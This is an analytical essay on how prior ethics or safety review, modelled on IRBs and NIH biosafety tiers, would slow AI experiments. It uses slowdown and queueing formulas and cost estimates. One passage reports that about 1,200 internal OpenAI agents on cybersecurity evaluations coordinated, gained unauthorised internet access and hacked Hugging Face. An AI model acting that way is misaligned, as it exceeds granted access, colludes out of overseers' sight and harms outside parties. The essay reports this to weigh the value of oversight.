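Adding computers speeds up a study with human participants much less, because the researchers have to find people, get their consent and wait for their answers, whether the study concerns a drug or a chatbot's advice. Studies with human participants are also the part of AI research that IRBs are most likely to review already.

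These examples show that experiment cycles range from minutes to months, but they can't show what share of experiments falls at either end. Epoch AI's table covers only notable models, and researchers who build systems for rapid experimentation choose tasks that run quickly.

### When AI agents run the experiments

Karpathy's agent could work while he slept, and other developers now leave agents to work for long periods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. People chose the problem and the scoring method,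 and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Google DeepMind lets AI agents control part of its computing budget. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that the agents use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. DeepMind has not disclosed the size of that share.

Adding agents and GPUs increases the number of experiments but not the hours human reviewers have to check them. Karpathy's 700 changes came from one agent working for two days on one GPU. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each change would need about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

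Anthropic has run into a version of this problem with ordinary software. By May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but human code review still became a new bottleneck. The company explains this with Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a change takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 1.9, a little over a fivefold gain, and review goes from a tenth of the time to more than half.

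One response is to automate some of the review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are made. When the company tested it on past claude.ai incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. In Gao and colleagues' system, agents criticise each other's proposals before anyone uses computing time on them. Reviewing experiments before they start is clearly possible at this speed if the reviewer is also a machine. But these reviewers look for bugs and weak ideas, so they may not recognise a dangerous experiment.

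Another response is to save human attention for the few results that matter most. In *Weight Coding* (2026), an agent edited the internal numbers of a large recommender system, software that chooses what to show its users. It tried more than 2,000 edits on recorded data. Engineers left these experiments to the agent, then chose which of the successful edits to test on the live service and decided from those tests what to release. This approach makes sense if the main danger comes from release, but it would not catch an experiment that is dangerous to run.

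People still do a lot of the work, at least at Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that humans remained involved even as some components were becoming automated. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, called recursive self-improvement (using AI to help build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faster releases are hard to reconcile with no significant acceleration, unless a good deal changed within weeks or the two statements are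 about different things.

The 88% figure shows that a person is involved in most code changes, but not that prior review would add little. One code change can lead to a single experiment or to hundreds. The person steering a change is also usually part of the team that wants it to work. Prior review requires approval from someone else, whose hours would be added to those the team already spends.

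## What would the same delay do to a machine learning project?

A 60-day wait for approval adds about 5.5% to the length of a three-year clinical trial. The same wait before a single four-hour machine learning experiment would make it take 361 times as long. Both figures come from one formula with only a few inputs.

### The slowdown factor

- *E* is the length of one experiment cycle.
- *D* is the review delay for one approval.
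- *k* is the number of successive experiments that one approval covers. Experiments that run side by side count as one, because none of them waits for another.
- *q* is the share of approvals that need review. The rest are automatic and take no time.
- *h* is the share of the delay that researchers fill with other useful work.
- *S* is the slowdown factor, meaning project time with review divided by project time without it.

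Suppose a project has *N* successive experiments. Without review it takes *NE*. With review, the researchers need *N*/*k* approvals, and a share *q* of these involve a wait of *D*. Useful work fills part of each wait, so the time lost per wait is *D*(1 − *h*). The project therefore takes *NE* + (*N*/*k*)*qD*(1 − *h*). Dividing this by *NE* cancels *N* and gives

*S* = 1 + *qD*(1 − *h*) / (*kE*).

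The formula assumes that researchers request approval for each group of experiments only after seeing the previous group's results, and that they start none of the new experiments before approval. It also assumes that the committee eventually approves everything and, least realistically, that researchers run the same experiments they would have run without review.

*D* should be the mean delay, but the biomedical offices mostly publish medians. In a project with many approvals the waits add up, so a few slow reviews can lengthen the total without changing the median. If nine reviews in ten take one day and the tenth takes 30, the median is one day but the mean is 3.9.

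In the simplest cases, each approval covers one experiment (*k* = 1), everything needs review (*q* = 1) and no other useful work gets done during the wait (*h* = 0). The formula then reduces to *S* = 1 + *D*/*E*.

| Work | Experiment cycle | Review delay | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 3 years | 60 days | 1.055 |
| Frontier training run | 90 days | 5 days | 1.056 |
| Frontier training run | 90 days | 60 days | 1.67 |
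| Medium-sized experiment | 4 hours | 60 days | 361 |
| Small training run | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 13 |
| Small training run | 5 minutes | 60 days | 17,281 |

If frontier runs now take longer than the assumed 90 days, their true slowdown is a little smaller than in the table.

Only the ratio of delay to cycle length matters here. A five-day review slows a frontier run about as much as a 60-day review slows a three-year trial. Someone who finds the biomedical burden tolerable could therefore consistently accept the five-day review, but should not conclude that small experiments can also wait days. If we accept at most a 10% slowdown, the trial can wait 110 days for approval, the frontier run nine days, the four-hour experiment 24 minutes, and the five-minute run 30 seconds.

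The largest number in the table suggests that this kind of research would stop. The 700 changes that Karpathy's agent tried in two days would take about 115 years if each had to wait 60 days. Even a one-hour check before each change would turn 58 hours of training into more than 31 days.

### Run length is not the same as cycle length

*E* should include more than the length of the training run, which is the figure researchers often report. Leaving out the rest can overstate the slowdown by a lot. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divides the time for one trial into running, evaluation, queueing and logging, and researchers or agents also need time to decide what to try next.

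*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research programme in which an agent tested changes to a model's design over about ten weeks. The programme included around 130 substantive training runs, about one every 13 hours, with a median length of about 2.5 hours. If the runs were strictly successive, a one-day review before each would add 130 days to the original 70, slowing the programme by a factor of 2.9. Using the median run length for *E* instead gives a factor of 10.6.

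A factor of 2.9 is still a heavy burden. Even with a review faster than almost any in the biomedical data, the ten-week programme would take more than six months.

### One approval for many experiments

Biomedical committees usually approve a protocol rather than each experiment, and the same arrangement for machine learning would make *k* much larger. Suppose one approval covers 700 successive five-minute runs, which take 58 hours in total. A one-day review then gives

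*S* = 1 + 24/58.3 = 1.41,

so the researchers finish after about three and a half days instead of two and a half. This seems tolerable for some kinds of work. With a 60-day review, however, *S* is 25.7, and two and a half days of experiments take more than two months.

Grouping therefore helps only if review is also quick. For a 60-day review to slow the project by only 10%, one approval would have to cover 600 days of successive work, or 172,800 five-minute runs. A committee could probably say little about what those runs would contain.

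Running experiments in parallel increases the slowdown factor because it shortens the project but not the review. If the researchers ran the 700 experiments in 28 batches of 25, the project would take 140 minutes. A one-day review would then give a slowdown factor of 11.3, compared with 1.41 when the experiments ran one at a time.

Reviewing fewer requests has a similar effect to grouping them. Suppose researchers need approval for each four-hour experiment, but 95% of approvals are automatic, so *q* is 0.05. With a one-day review, *S* falls from 7 to 1.3. With a 60-day review, it falls from 361 to 19, which would still end most projects of this kind.

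### Reviewer capacity

The formula treats *D* as fixed, but the delay depends on how many requests the reviewers receive. If a laboratory starts a hundred runs a night and each needs ten minutes of review, each night's runs require 16.7 hours of review. Two people working eight-hour days have only 16 hours. They fall behind by just four requests a day, but after 250 working days 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about two working weeks for review.

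Larger teams of agents would need far more review. The ten agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* completed 18.15 trials an hour. If each trial took ten minutes to review, keeping up would require slightly more than three reviewers working around the clock.

Hiring just enough reviewers to cover the work is not enough either, because requests arrive unevenly. The simplest formula from queueing theory shows why:

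*W* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*).

Here *W* is the average time from request to decision, *s* is the service time, meaning the average time a reviewer spends on one request, and *ρ* is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. If *s* is ten minutes, a reviewer who is busy half the time takes 20 minutes on average to answer a request. At 90% utilisation the average is 100 minutes, and at 99% it is nearly 17 hours. A busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up when several requests arrive together, so an office that wants quick decisions has to pay its reviewers for some time when they have nothing to review.

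In the slowdown formula, a ten-minute review of each five-minute run gives *S* = 3 if the reviewer is free. At 90% utilisation, *S* rises to 21, although each review still takes ten minutes.

This version of the queue formula assumes a single reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and service times that vary widely around their average. Waits would be shorter at the same utilisation if several reviewers shared one queue. A single agent that has to wait for each answer can't create a backlog, because it doesn't send another request until it has run the last experiment. The formula fits best when many unrelated projects share one review office, which is roughly how IRBs work.

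It also leaves out office hours. If an agent asks for approval at six on Friday evening and the reviewer returns at nine on Monday morning, the request waits 63 hours even if the queue is empty. That delay would hardly affect a clinical trial, but it is longer than all 700 of Karpathy's runs combined.

### What can researchers do while they wait?

So far *h* has been zero, which is too pessimistic for many projects. A researcher waiting for approval can prepare data, plan the analysis, or write up earlier results. If the project needed that work anyway, the time isn't lost.

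Researchers have only so much useful work to do while they wait, though. If the researcher waiting to run the four-hour experiment has a week of planning to do, that fills 12% of a 60-day delay, and *S* falls from 361 to 319. Even if useful work filled 90% of the delay, *S* would still be 37.

The researcher could also work on another project, which keeps them productive but does not speed up the first project. If *h* includes work on other projects, *S* measures how much less the researcher gets done overall instead of how much later a particular project finishes. Someone who needs a result by a certain date would care about how late that project finishes.

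Some teams already organise their work around long waits. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes agents that improve large recommender systems, where one experiment takes hours to days. Working on one idea at a time would be impractical, so the system works on several at once, each at a different stage, and completes multiple experiments a week. A one-day review probably wouldn't slow it much, because other ideas could go ahead while one waited.

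Handling many experiments in parallel is harder for people than for their computers. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who build and maintain machine learning systems. Several found it too taxing to keep track of all the experiments their computers could run at once. One had tried a lot of parallel work and became more productive by spending a week at a time on one idea. *Multitasking Across Industry Projects* (2020), a study of developers at a software company, likewise found that focusing on fewer projects was associated with higher productivity. This correlation may not be causal, because developers may take on more projects for reasons that also make them less productive.

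A developer interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) called delays of five or ten minutes the worst, because they are too short to do anything else but long enough to be very inconvenient. So for a person, *h* is probably close to zero for a ten-minute review, higher for a one-day review, and lower again for a 60-day review of a small project, once the other work runs out. An AI agent can use a ten-minute gap more easily if it has work that doesn't depend on the missing result.

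A laboratory might instead try to make up for lost time by using more GPUs. When Gao and colleagues let their agents run experiments on four GPUs instead of one, the average time per experiment fell by a factor of 2.18. That saves 54% of the original time, so it can offset a review delay of at most about half an experiment cycle, or less than three minutes for a five-minute run.

Waiting might also improve research. One engineer whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed criticised the habit of launching experiments just to keep GPUs busy, without thinking about which would be most valuable. A compulsory pause might encourage more thought. If researchers then needed only half as many experiments to reach the same result, *S* would overstate the burden. But engineers who want to think for longer can do so without a review requirement, and another engineer in the study called the rate of experimentation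 the most important measure of performance.

### Costs that the slowdown factor leaves out

The slowdown factor gives every project-day the same weight, although some days cost much more than others. Suppose a developer has set aside 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a 90-day training run, and review delays the start by five days. The slowdown is only 5.6%, but the delay uses up 1.2 million GPU-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $7.99 per B200 hour in November 2026, which would put the cost at about $9.6 million. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a composite price of $3.68, apparently from April, which gives $4.4 million.

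These are upper estimates, because the developer would lose the full amount only if the chips sat idle. A company with other work ready could run that instead, and a researcher who rents one GPU by the hour can wait for approval before renting it. The cost falls mainly on developers who have reserved a large cluster for one job and don't know exactly when they can begin.

Review may also change which experiments researchers run. If each approval takes weeks, they have a strong reason to submit one long list of experiments at the start. They would then be unable to use earlier results to choose later experiments. Random search did poorly in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, which suggests that this could seriously harm the research. The project's slowdown factor could look quite good even though the research had become much worse.

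Some safeguards use computing power without making anyone wait for approval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it) that it monitors. If chips are the limiting factor, the monitored work could take up to 20% longer, but *D* would still be zero.

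The same document reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. For an assumed 90-day run, a two-week delay gives *S* = 1.16. OpenAI says that stricter security for its research environments also caused "great cost and delays", but gives no total. The pause shows that a frontier developer accepted a delay of weeks because it thought the alternative was worse. It is not an estimate of the burden of prior review, because OpenAI was strengthening its own safeguards rather than waiting for a committee.

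### When is the delay worth it?

A slowdown may be worthwhile if the review prevents harm. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the pause, around 1,200 internal OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity evaluations separately had coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that prevented this would have been worth some delay, although it isn't clear that a reviewer reading the plan would have foreseen it. The incident also shows that an experiment can be dangerous even when nobody is training a frontier model.

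In the simplest comparison, review is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, is greater than the cost of the delay. If the $9.6 million of idle chips is the whole cost, and the training run could cause $10 billion of damage, review is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of that damage by at least about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to think of a harm from a five-minute run of a tiny language model on one GPU that would justify a 60-day delay.

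Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, attempts a comparison of this kind for AI development as a whole. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The danger has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a model in use and adds up month by month, while "step hazard" comes from training a stronger model and depends on how much more capable it is, not on how long the training takes.

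Slowing down therefore adds risk as well as delaying progress. The same gain in capability takes more months, which leaves step hazard unchanged but increases state hazard. The delay reduces total risk only if safety research during the extra time lowers the danger by more than that increase. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same type of model, and there too the value of delay depends on which effect is larger.

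In one of Gan's scenarios, the developer first puts all its computing into safety research, then resumes development and uses any spare computing for safety. On Gan's assumptions, this reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These numbers depend heavily on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. They are better evidence of how the trade-off works than of its size.

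Gan's developer uses the delay for safety research, whereas a request for approval may spend most of its 60 days in a queue. The wait produces no safety knowledge by itself, and the developer's existing models remain in use. Prior review can still reduce the danger if the committee stops a bad experiment or makes it safer, but only the hours someone spends examining the plan contribute to that benefit.

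## When would biomedical figures overstate the burden?

An AI developer that reviewed its own experiments could avoid much of the work and waiting involved in biomedical review. It would not need a second hospital's committee to agree, and there would usually be no consent form, no insurer to bill and no monthly meeting to wait for. The time saved would depend on how much of the biomedical turnaround time each of these takes up and whether the published figures include it.

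### Duplicate review at many sites

Traditionally, every hospital in a multisite trial had its own IRB review the same protocol. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies that went to 35 other IRBs after the coordinating centres' IRBs had approved them. The median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, and the slowest took 139.

American rules now require a single IRB to review most federally funded research at several sites. To make this easier, the government funded SMART IRB, a standard agreement under which one institution accepts another's review, so institutions don't have to negotiate terms for each study. More than 1,300 institutions have joined, according to Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial*.

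If duplicate review caused most of the delay, sharing a review should save a lot of time, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* covers 85 sites that used one central IRB. Some relied on it through the SMART IRB agreement, and others also kept a local review. The SMART IRB sites had the longest median times, both to settle their local arrangements and to get the central IRB's approval. The sites were not assigned at random, so slower institutions may have been more likely to use the agreement.

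*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that helps explain the result. Most institutions that rely on another's IRB still require an internal submission, and some repeat the whole assessment. The lead research team also has to relay messages between the central IRB and every site, usually without training or staff for it. For low-risk studies, workshop participants thought a shared review often took more work than separate local approvals.

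The agreements also take time. Linke and colleagues report that the first 161 sites in StrokeNet, a network for stroke trials, took a median of 27 days to sign up to its central IRB. When the network renewed its agreements years later, sites took more than 100 days on average. Linke and colleagues blame out-of-date contacts and a lack of urgency, since the old agreements had not yet expired.

Shared review therefore seems to replace some duplicate work with coordination. A developer working alone needs neither, so it would avoid this part of the biomedical delay. It could still face that delay if a partner company or a government agency also had to approve the experiment.

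### Extra committees and consent forms

Many trials need reviews from other committees as well as the IRB. At the University of California, San Diego, these reviews added a median of 36 days after IRB approval, according to *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* (Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues, 2018). During that time the university would not release the consent form, so the study could not start.

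Consent forms were delayed partly because three offices had a say in the section that tells participants what they might have to pay. Those costs depend on the contract with the sponsor and on an analysis of what insurers will cover. Researchers often blamed the IRB because every delay left them waiting for the consent form to be released.

A typical machine learning experiment has no participants and no insurer, so this 36-day wait wouldn't arise. But subtracting 36 days from a published turnaround time would be a mistake, because most of those figures stop at IRB approval and don't include the wait. Washington University in St. Louis also counts other committees' time separately. WashU (2026) gives a 2025 median of 40 days for full board review, and subtracting 36 would leave an implausibly short four days.

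Reviews by other committees can also slow the IRB's own approval, as the gap between the two groups of University of California campuses suggests. San Diego's large multisite trials had a median of three such reviews, compared with about one at the other campuses. Some of these reviews were probably unnecessary. One San Diego IRB repeated the scientific review of commercial trials whose protocols it could not change. That IRB became as fast as the others after the university gave the slowest committees' chairs more training and showed them their review times.

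Consent forms take up time even when only the IRB is involved. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, they drew the most requests for changes (65), about 35% of which concerned readability and grammar. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, built a library of standard consent language, reorganised its review process and hired more staff. *Protocol Activation Model Leads to Reduction in Time-to-IRB Approval* (2020) reports that the median time to IRB approval fell from 135 days in 2017 to 80 in 2018. The centre made all three changes together, so the figures don't show how much the library contributed.

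Staffing may matter more than any of this. At San Diego, the number of new applications per IRB staff member rose only from 69 to 72 between 2013 and 2016, but the median time for staff review rose from 13 days to 25. The queueing formula shows how this could happen. If staff were already busy 92% of the time, 4% more work would bring them to 96% and double the average wait. An AI developer could avoid this delay by paying for spare reviewers, but it could just as easily hire too few and have the same delay.

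### Waiting for meetings and answers

Committees that meet rarely make studies wait. If a committee meets every *T* days, and submissions arrive at random, a study waits *T*/2 days on average for its first meeting. If it then has to come back *r* times, and each set of revisions is ready for the next meeting, the average total is

*wait* = *T*(½ + *r*).

If a committee meets every 30 days and sends a study back once, the study waits 45 days for meetings on average. With daily meetings it would wait a day and a half, although revisions often take longer than a day. Daily meetings are possible, at least for a business that specialises in review. Advarra, a commercial IRB, says its American board meets every weekday. Caligiuri and colleagues also found shorter review times where committees met more often, but they studied only five campuses, so this is weak evidence that more frequent meetings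 caused the shorter times.

The Medical College of Wisconsin in Milwaukee tried to remove the correspondence instead. In its "real-time IRB", the lead researcher and a colleague attend the meeting. If the committee wants a small change, one of them edits the application during the meeting, and the committee approves the study before the meeting ends. Ryan Spellecy, who directs the programme, gives the example of an application that says the study will enrol 30 people when the consent form says 40. Resolving that mismatch by correspondence after the meeting took a week or two. Resolving such problems during the meeting makes it three to ten minutes longer.

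According to Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%*, turnaround fell from 70.6 days to 20 by 2018 and averaged 18 days in 2019. But the team's published summary gives an overall reduction of 40%, which would leave about 42 days. The two figures may cover different studies or measure turnaround from different starting points. Until someone reconciles them, 40% is the safer figure to use.

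Both figures probably make the method look better than it is. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment* was open to researchers who volunteered and had had at least three protocols approved at their first meeting in the previous two years, so their studies would have been relatively fast anyway. The college's current *Real Time IRB Nomination Request* page requires all other committees to have finished, so some of the waiting may now happen before the review time is counted. Under the college's *Eligibility and Expectations for Real Time IRB Review*, commercial sponsors must answer questions within 24 hours. Each meeting takes only one real-time study because the process needs an extra staff member.

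The researcher's attendance may not explain the time saved. Relias Media's *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency* describes research that found no apparent difference in efficiency between IRBs that invited researchers to meetings and those that did not. Milwaukee also let researchers make the changes during the meeting and aimed to schedule each study within 14 to 20 days of submission. That target accounts for nearly all of the 18 days that remained and is close to the 22-day median Boston University recently reported for ordinary full board review.

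Still, the experiment supports the view that much of a long turnaround is waiting and correspondence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison provides some further evidence. In *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Efficiency Project showing early success*, Kassulke reports that it cut the median wait for staff to look at an application from 22 days to 10, while the median time to approval fell from 80 days to 45. Like the Milwaukee figures, these compare one institution with its own past, so other changes may also have shortened the times.

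The conditions Milwaukee had to arrange specially would be normal inside an AI company. The same researchers would apply repeatedly, they could edit their plans immediately, and they could usually message the person able to accept a change. A company's review therefore need not take 60 days just because a hospital's does.

Even if the wait fell to 20 days, short experiments would still be slowed greatly. If each four-hour experiment needed its own approval, the slowdown factor would fall only from 361 to 121. If reviewers spent ten uninterrupted hours on each AI experiment, about the staff time that an active IRB study takes in a year, the factor would be 3.5 for the four-hour experiment and about 1.005 for a 90-day frontier run. Working hours are a better starting point than turnaround for estimating the burden of an efficient internal review, but that burden would still be heavy if every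 small experiment needed ten hours of review, even with no waiting.

### What software can check

Reviewers could spend much less time on each experiment if software did the routine checks. A clinical protocol is mostly prose, so a person has to notice when it contradicts the consent form. By contrast, much of a machine learning experiment is already in files that a program can read. The code and settings usually specify the model, training data, number of training steps and machines to use.

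Suppose a developer lets small experiments start automatically if they use a model below a certain size, data from an approved list, and machines without internet access. A program could check these conditions in seconds and send any experiment that doesn't meet them to a person. After the run, it could compare the logs with the approved settings to see whether the researcher had changed anything. A mismatch like Milwaukee's, 30 participants versus 40, would never need a meeting.

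The savings depend heavily on how often the program refers an experiment to a person. If human review takes a day and the automatic check takes almost no time, keeping the slowdown of successive four-hour experiments to 10% means referring no more than one in 60. For five-minute experiments, the limit is one in 2,880. A cautious program that referred 5% of experiments would exceed the first limit by a factor of three and the second by a factor of 144.

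Fixed rules also can't establish whether an experiment's purpose is acceptable or whether its likely result would be dangerous. Language models might help. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype for social scientists, who often have less access to ethics committees than medical researchers do. The researcher enters a proposal, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds. The report covers principles such as informed consent and confidentiality, gives a risk score from 1 to 5, and suggests changes. Grohmann also cites small trials in which general-purpose language models applied basic ethics standards to research proposals and flagged possible problems.

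This work shows that a model can produce a structured ethics report in under a minute, but not that a committee could safely approve studies based on one. EthicAlly helps researchers prepare for review, leaves the decision to the committee, and does not accept clinical research. Grohmann warns that a model may state falsehoods confidently or judge the same proposal differently at different times. Grohmann also warns that reviewers may think less carefully if they believe the model has done the work, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. Very little empirical research had examined how serious these problems are in ethics review. The more capable models released since then should make fewer errors, but it is still unsettled who is responsible for them.

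EthicAlly's principles also mostly concern the people being studied. An AI reviewer of machine learning experiments would have to judge different dangers, such as whether an agent could escape its test environment. Success in reviewing consent and confidentiality is little evidence that an AI could judge those dangers.

### What a faster internal review might lose

Some of the delay in biomedical review comes from keeping it independent, partly by including outside members on IRBs and biosafety committees. At San Diego, the studies that spent longest with the IRB often involved reviews of researchers' conflicts of interest. A company could approve experiments faster without these safeguards, but its reviewers would then work for the organisation that wants the results. They may own its shares or expect to join the research team next year.

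In the real-time IRB, researchers and committee members get to know each other. Spellecy thinks this is a benefit because researchers then feel more comfortable asking questions. In a company, the same familiarity could make it harder for reviewers to refuse a colleague's experiment the week before a deadline.

This is a serious objection to purely internal review, but it doesn't justify a two-month wait. An outside reviewer can be quick if the developer pays for the reviewer's time and provides access to the code. Advarra is outside the institutions whose research it reviews and still meets every weekday. Secrecy is probably the harder problem for an AI developer, since an outsider would need to see plans that competitors want. Some of the time saved by dropping hospital procedures might go into arranging that access.

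AI hazards also lack settled categories. A biosafety committee can start from the risk group of a known organism, whereas Jordan's proposed groups for AI leave it unclear where an ordinary language model belongs. Unclear categories cause delay even in an established system. At San Diego, studies that only observed patients or used their records took longer to approve than clinical trials, although they are usually less risky. Researchers had misunderstood the rules and asked for exemptions or expedited review when they needed full committee review, and 63% of the applications for these studies wrongly described the work as a clinical trial. AI researchers and reviewers would start with less guidance, so early reviews might be slow for reasons unrelated to hospitals, or fast because nobody knew what to look for.

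Automated checks are similarly limited because they find only the problems someone designed them to find. At one Milwaukee meeting, the committee discussed a plan to disguise a trial drug by covering the infusion bag. A pharmacist on the committee pointed out that the drug comes in a bottle, so the plan wouldn't work. A program that compared the application with the consent form would have missed this, because both could describe the same impossible procedure.

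A program that checked model size could likewise approve an experiment on a small model whose danger lies in its data or in the tools it gives an agent. Researchers would learn what the program approves. If it limited the computing power of each run, they could split a large experiment into several small ones, perhaps without intending to avoid review. A developer could have people inspect a random sample of the approved experiments. Inspecting them after they had run would delay nobody, but it could only help prevent later dangerous experiments.

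## Can one approval cover many experiments?

Under biosafety review, many experiments can start without a wait. One protocol can cover a lot of work, and only the work that seems most dangerous goes through the slowest review.

### The NIH tiers

The current rules are the April 2024 version of the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they cover all such research at any organisation that receives NIH support for it, including projects that NIH does not fund. This version took effect in September 2024 and added requirements for gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

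NIH intends to replace the guidelines with the biosafety policy it proposed in August 2026. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the guidelines remain current until that policy is final. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months later, so the 2024 tiers will probably apply well into 2027.

NIH labels the tiers III-A to III-F. Some tiers refer to risk groups, which rank microbes from 1 (no disease in healthy adults) to 4 (the most dangerous).

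| Tier | What must happen before work starts | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | NIH's director and the IBC approve | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors use against it, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally |
| III-B | NIH's science policy office and the IBC approve | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin |
| III-C | The IBC at the trial site approves, along with any other required bodies | Giving a gene therapy to a trial participant |
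| III-D | The IBC approves | Inserting new genetic material into dengue virus, which is in Risk Group 2 |
| III-E | The researcher notifies the IBC when work starts | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only the lowest level of containment |
| III-F | Nothing under the guidelines | Copying DNA from a harmless organism in a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |

III-A review is slow because NIH has to publish the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment before its director can decide. A later experiment can avoid this step if the science policy office finds it equivalent to one that the director has already approved.

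For III-D and III-E, the researcher files a registration document that gives the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the organisms and carriers that will receive them, any foreign protein the researcher hopes to produce, and the containment conditions. The researcher doesn't have to list individual experiments.

Some experiments fit more than one tier. If one of those tiers is III-A, III-B or III-C, the researcher must follow that tier's rules. But an exemption under III-F overrides III-D and III-E, so exempt work doesn't need committee approval just because it also fits III-D.

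### Starting before the review

For III-E experiments, researchers must notify the committee when they start work. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* explains that the committee must still review and approve the work, but can do so after it has begun. The rule therefore removes the delay without reducing the effort of review.

This arrangement is fairly safe in biology because III-E mostly covers work that needs only the lowest level of containment. If the committee finds a mistake a month later, the experiment has probably done little harm, and most of the project has yet to be done.

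A machine learning project may be over before a committee first reviews it. Karpathy's 700 training runs took about two days, whereas Indiana University's biosafety committee typically took more than three weeks to first review a new protocol. If researchers could start as soon as they gave notice, a committee that slow would get a record of the runs but no chance to stop them. The record could still help it write better rules. But if a reviewer examined a 60-day project within a day of its start, more than 98% of the work would still lie ahead.

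Under NIH's draft policy, researchers could no longer begin some experiments as soon as they notify the committee. All research within the policy's scope would first need approval from NIH and the committee, from the committee alone, or, for lower-risk work, from one or more members acting for the committee. NIH says the policy removes red tape for low-risk research, and letting one member approve a project should save time for work that now waits for a meeting. But the policy would delay work that can now begin on notice.

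That wait could last weeks. At Indiana University, in the year to June 2024, new protocols took a median of 57 days to approve if they went to the full biosafety committee and 26 days if the biosafety officer reviewed them. Since the current guidelines don't let one person approve work on the committee's behalf, the officer's cases were presumably ones that didn't require committee approval. Having one person review protocols instead of a committee seems to have cut the wait by about half, but letting researchers simply give notice when they started work would have eliminated it.

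Biosafety professionals want individual reviewers to make more decisions. NIH (2026) summarizes meetings held before the draft, where participants said that review by one person suits some research and that sending all Risk Group 2 work to committees might overburden them. They wanted full committees to keep reviewing Risk Groups 3 and 4. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety, proposed a similar division in a letter to NIH that March, but its lowest tier also allowed registration without review. One of its examples was adding a new strain to an existing registration when the strain doesn't change the risk.

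### When the fast routes are slow

Indiana's biosafety committee publishes separate times for amendments and for findings that work is exempt. These are the figures from Indiana University for July 2021 to June 2022:

| Request | Number completed | Quarterly medians, days |
|---|---|---|
| Minor amendment | 159 | 1 to 2 |
| Major amendment | 16 | 14 to 63 |
| Finding that work is exempt | 14 | 37.5 to 41 |
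| New protocol, full committee | 24 | 53 to 59 |

Minor amendments made up 91% of all completed amendments, and most took a day or two. A few took much longer, so the mean was about five days, which is the better figure for a project that needs many minor amendments. Major amendments were slower, with medians of 14 to 19 days in three quarters and 63 days in the other quarter, which had only one case.

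Researchers waited a median of more than five weeks to learn that their work was exempt, which was longer than the committee's median time to first review a full protocol. There were only 14 cases, but the median wait was about the same in every quarter.

This wait comes from local rules. NIH doesn't require researchers to register exempt work with the committee, but many universities do. University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* requires registration. Since January 2025, the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Registration Process* has also required researchers to wait for a letter confirming the exemption. The university wants to confirm that the work is exempt and to have a record of it. Both aims are sensible, but keeping a record doesn't require anyone to wait.

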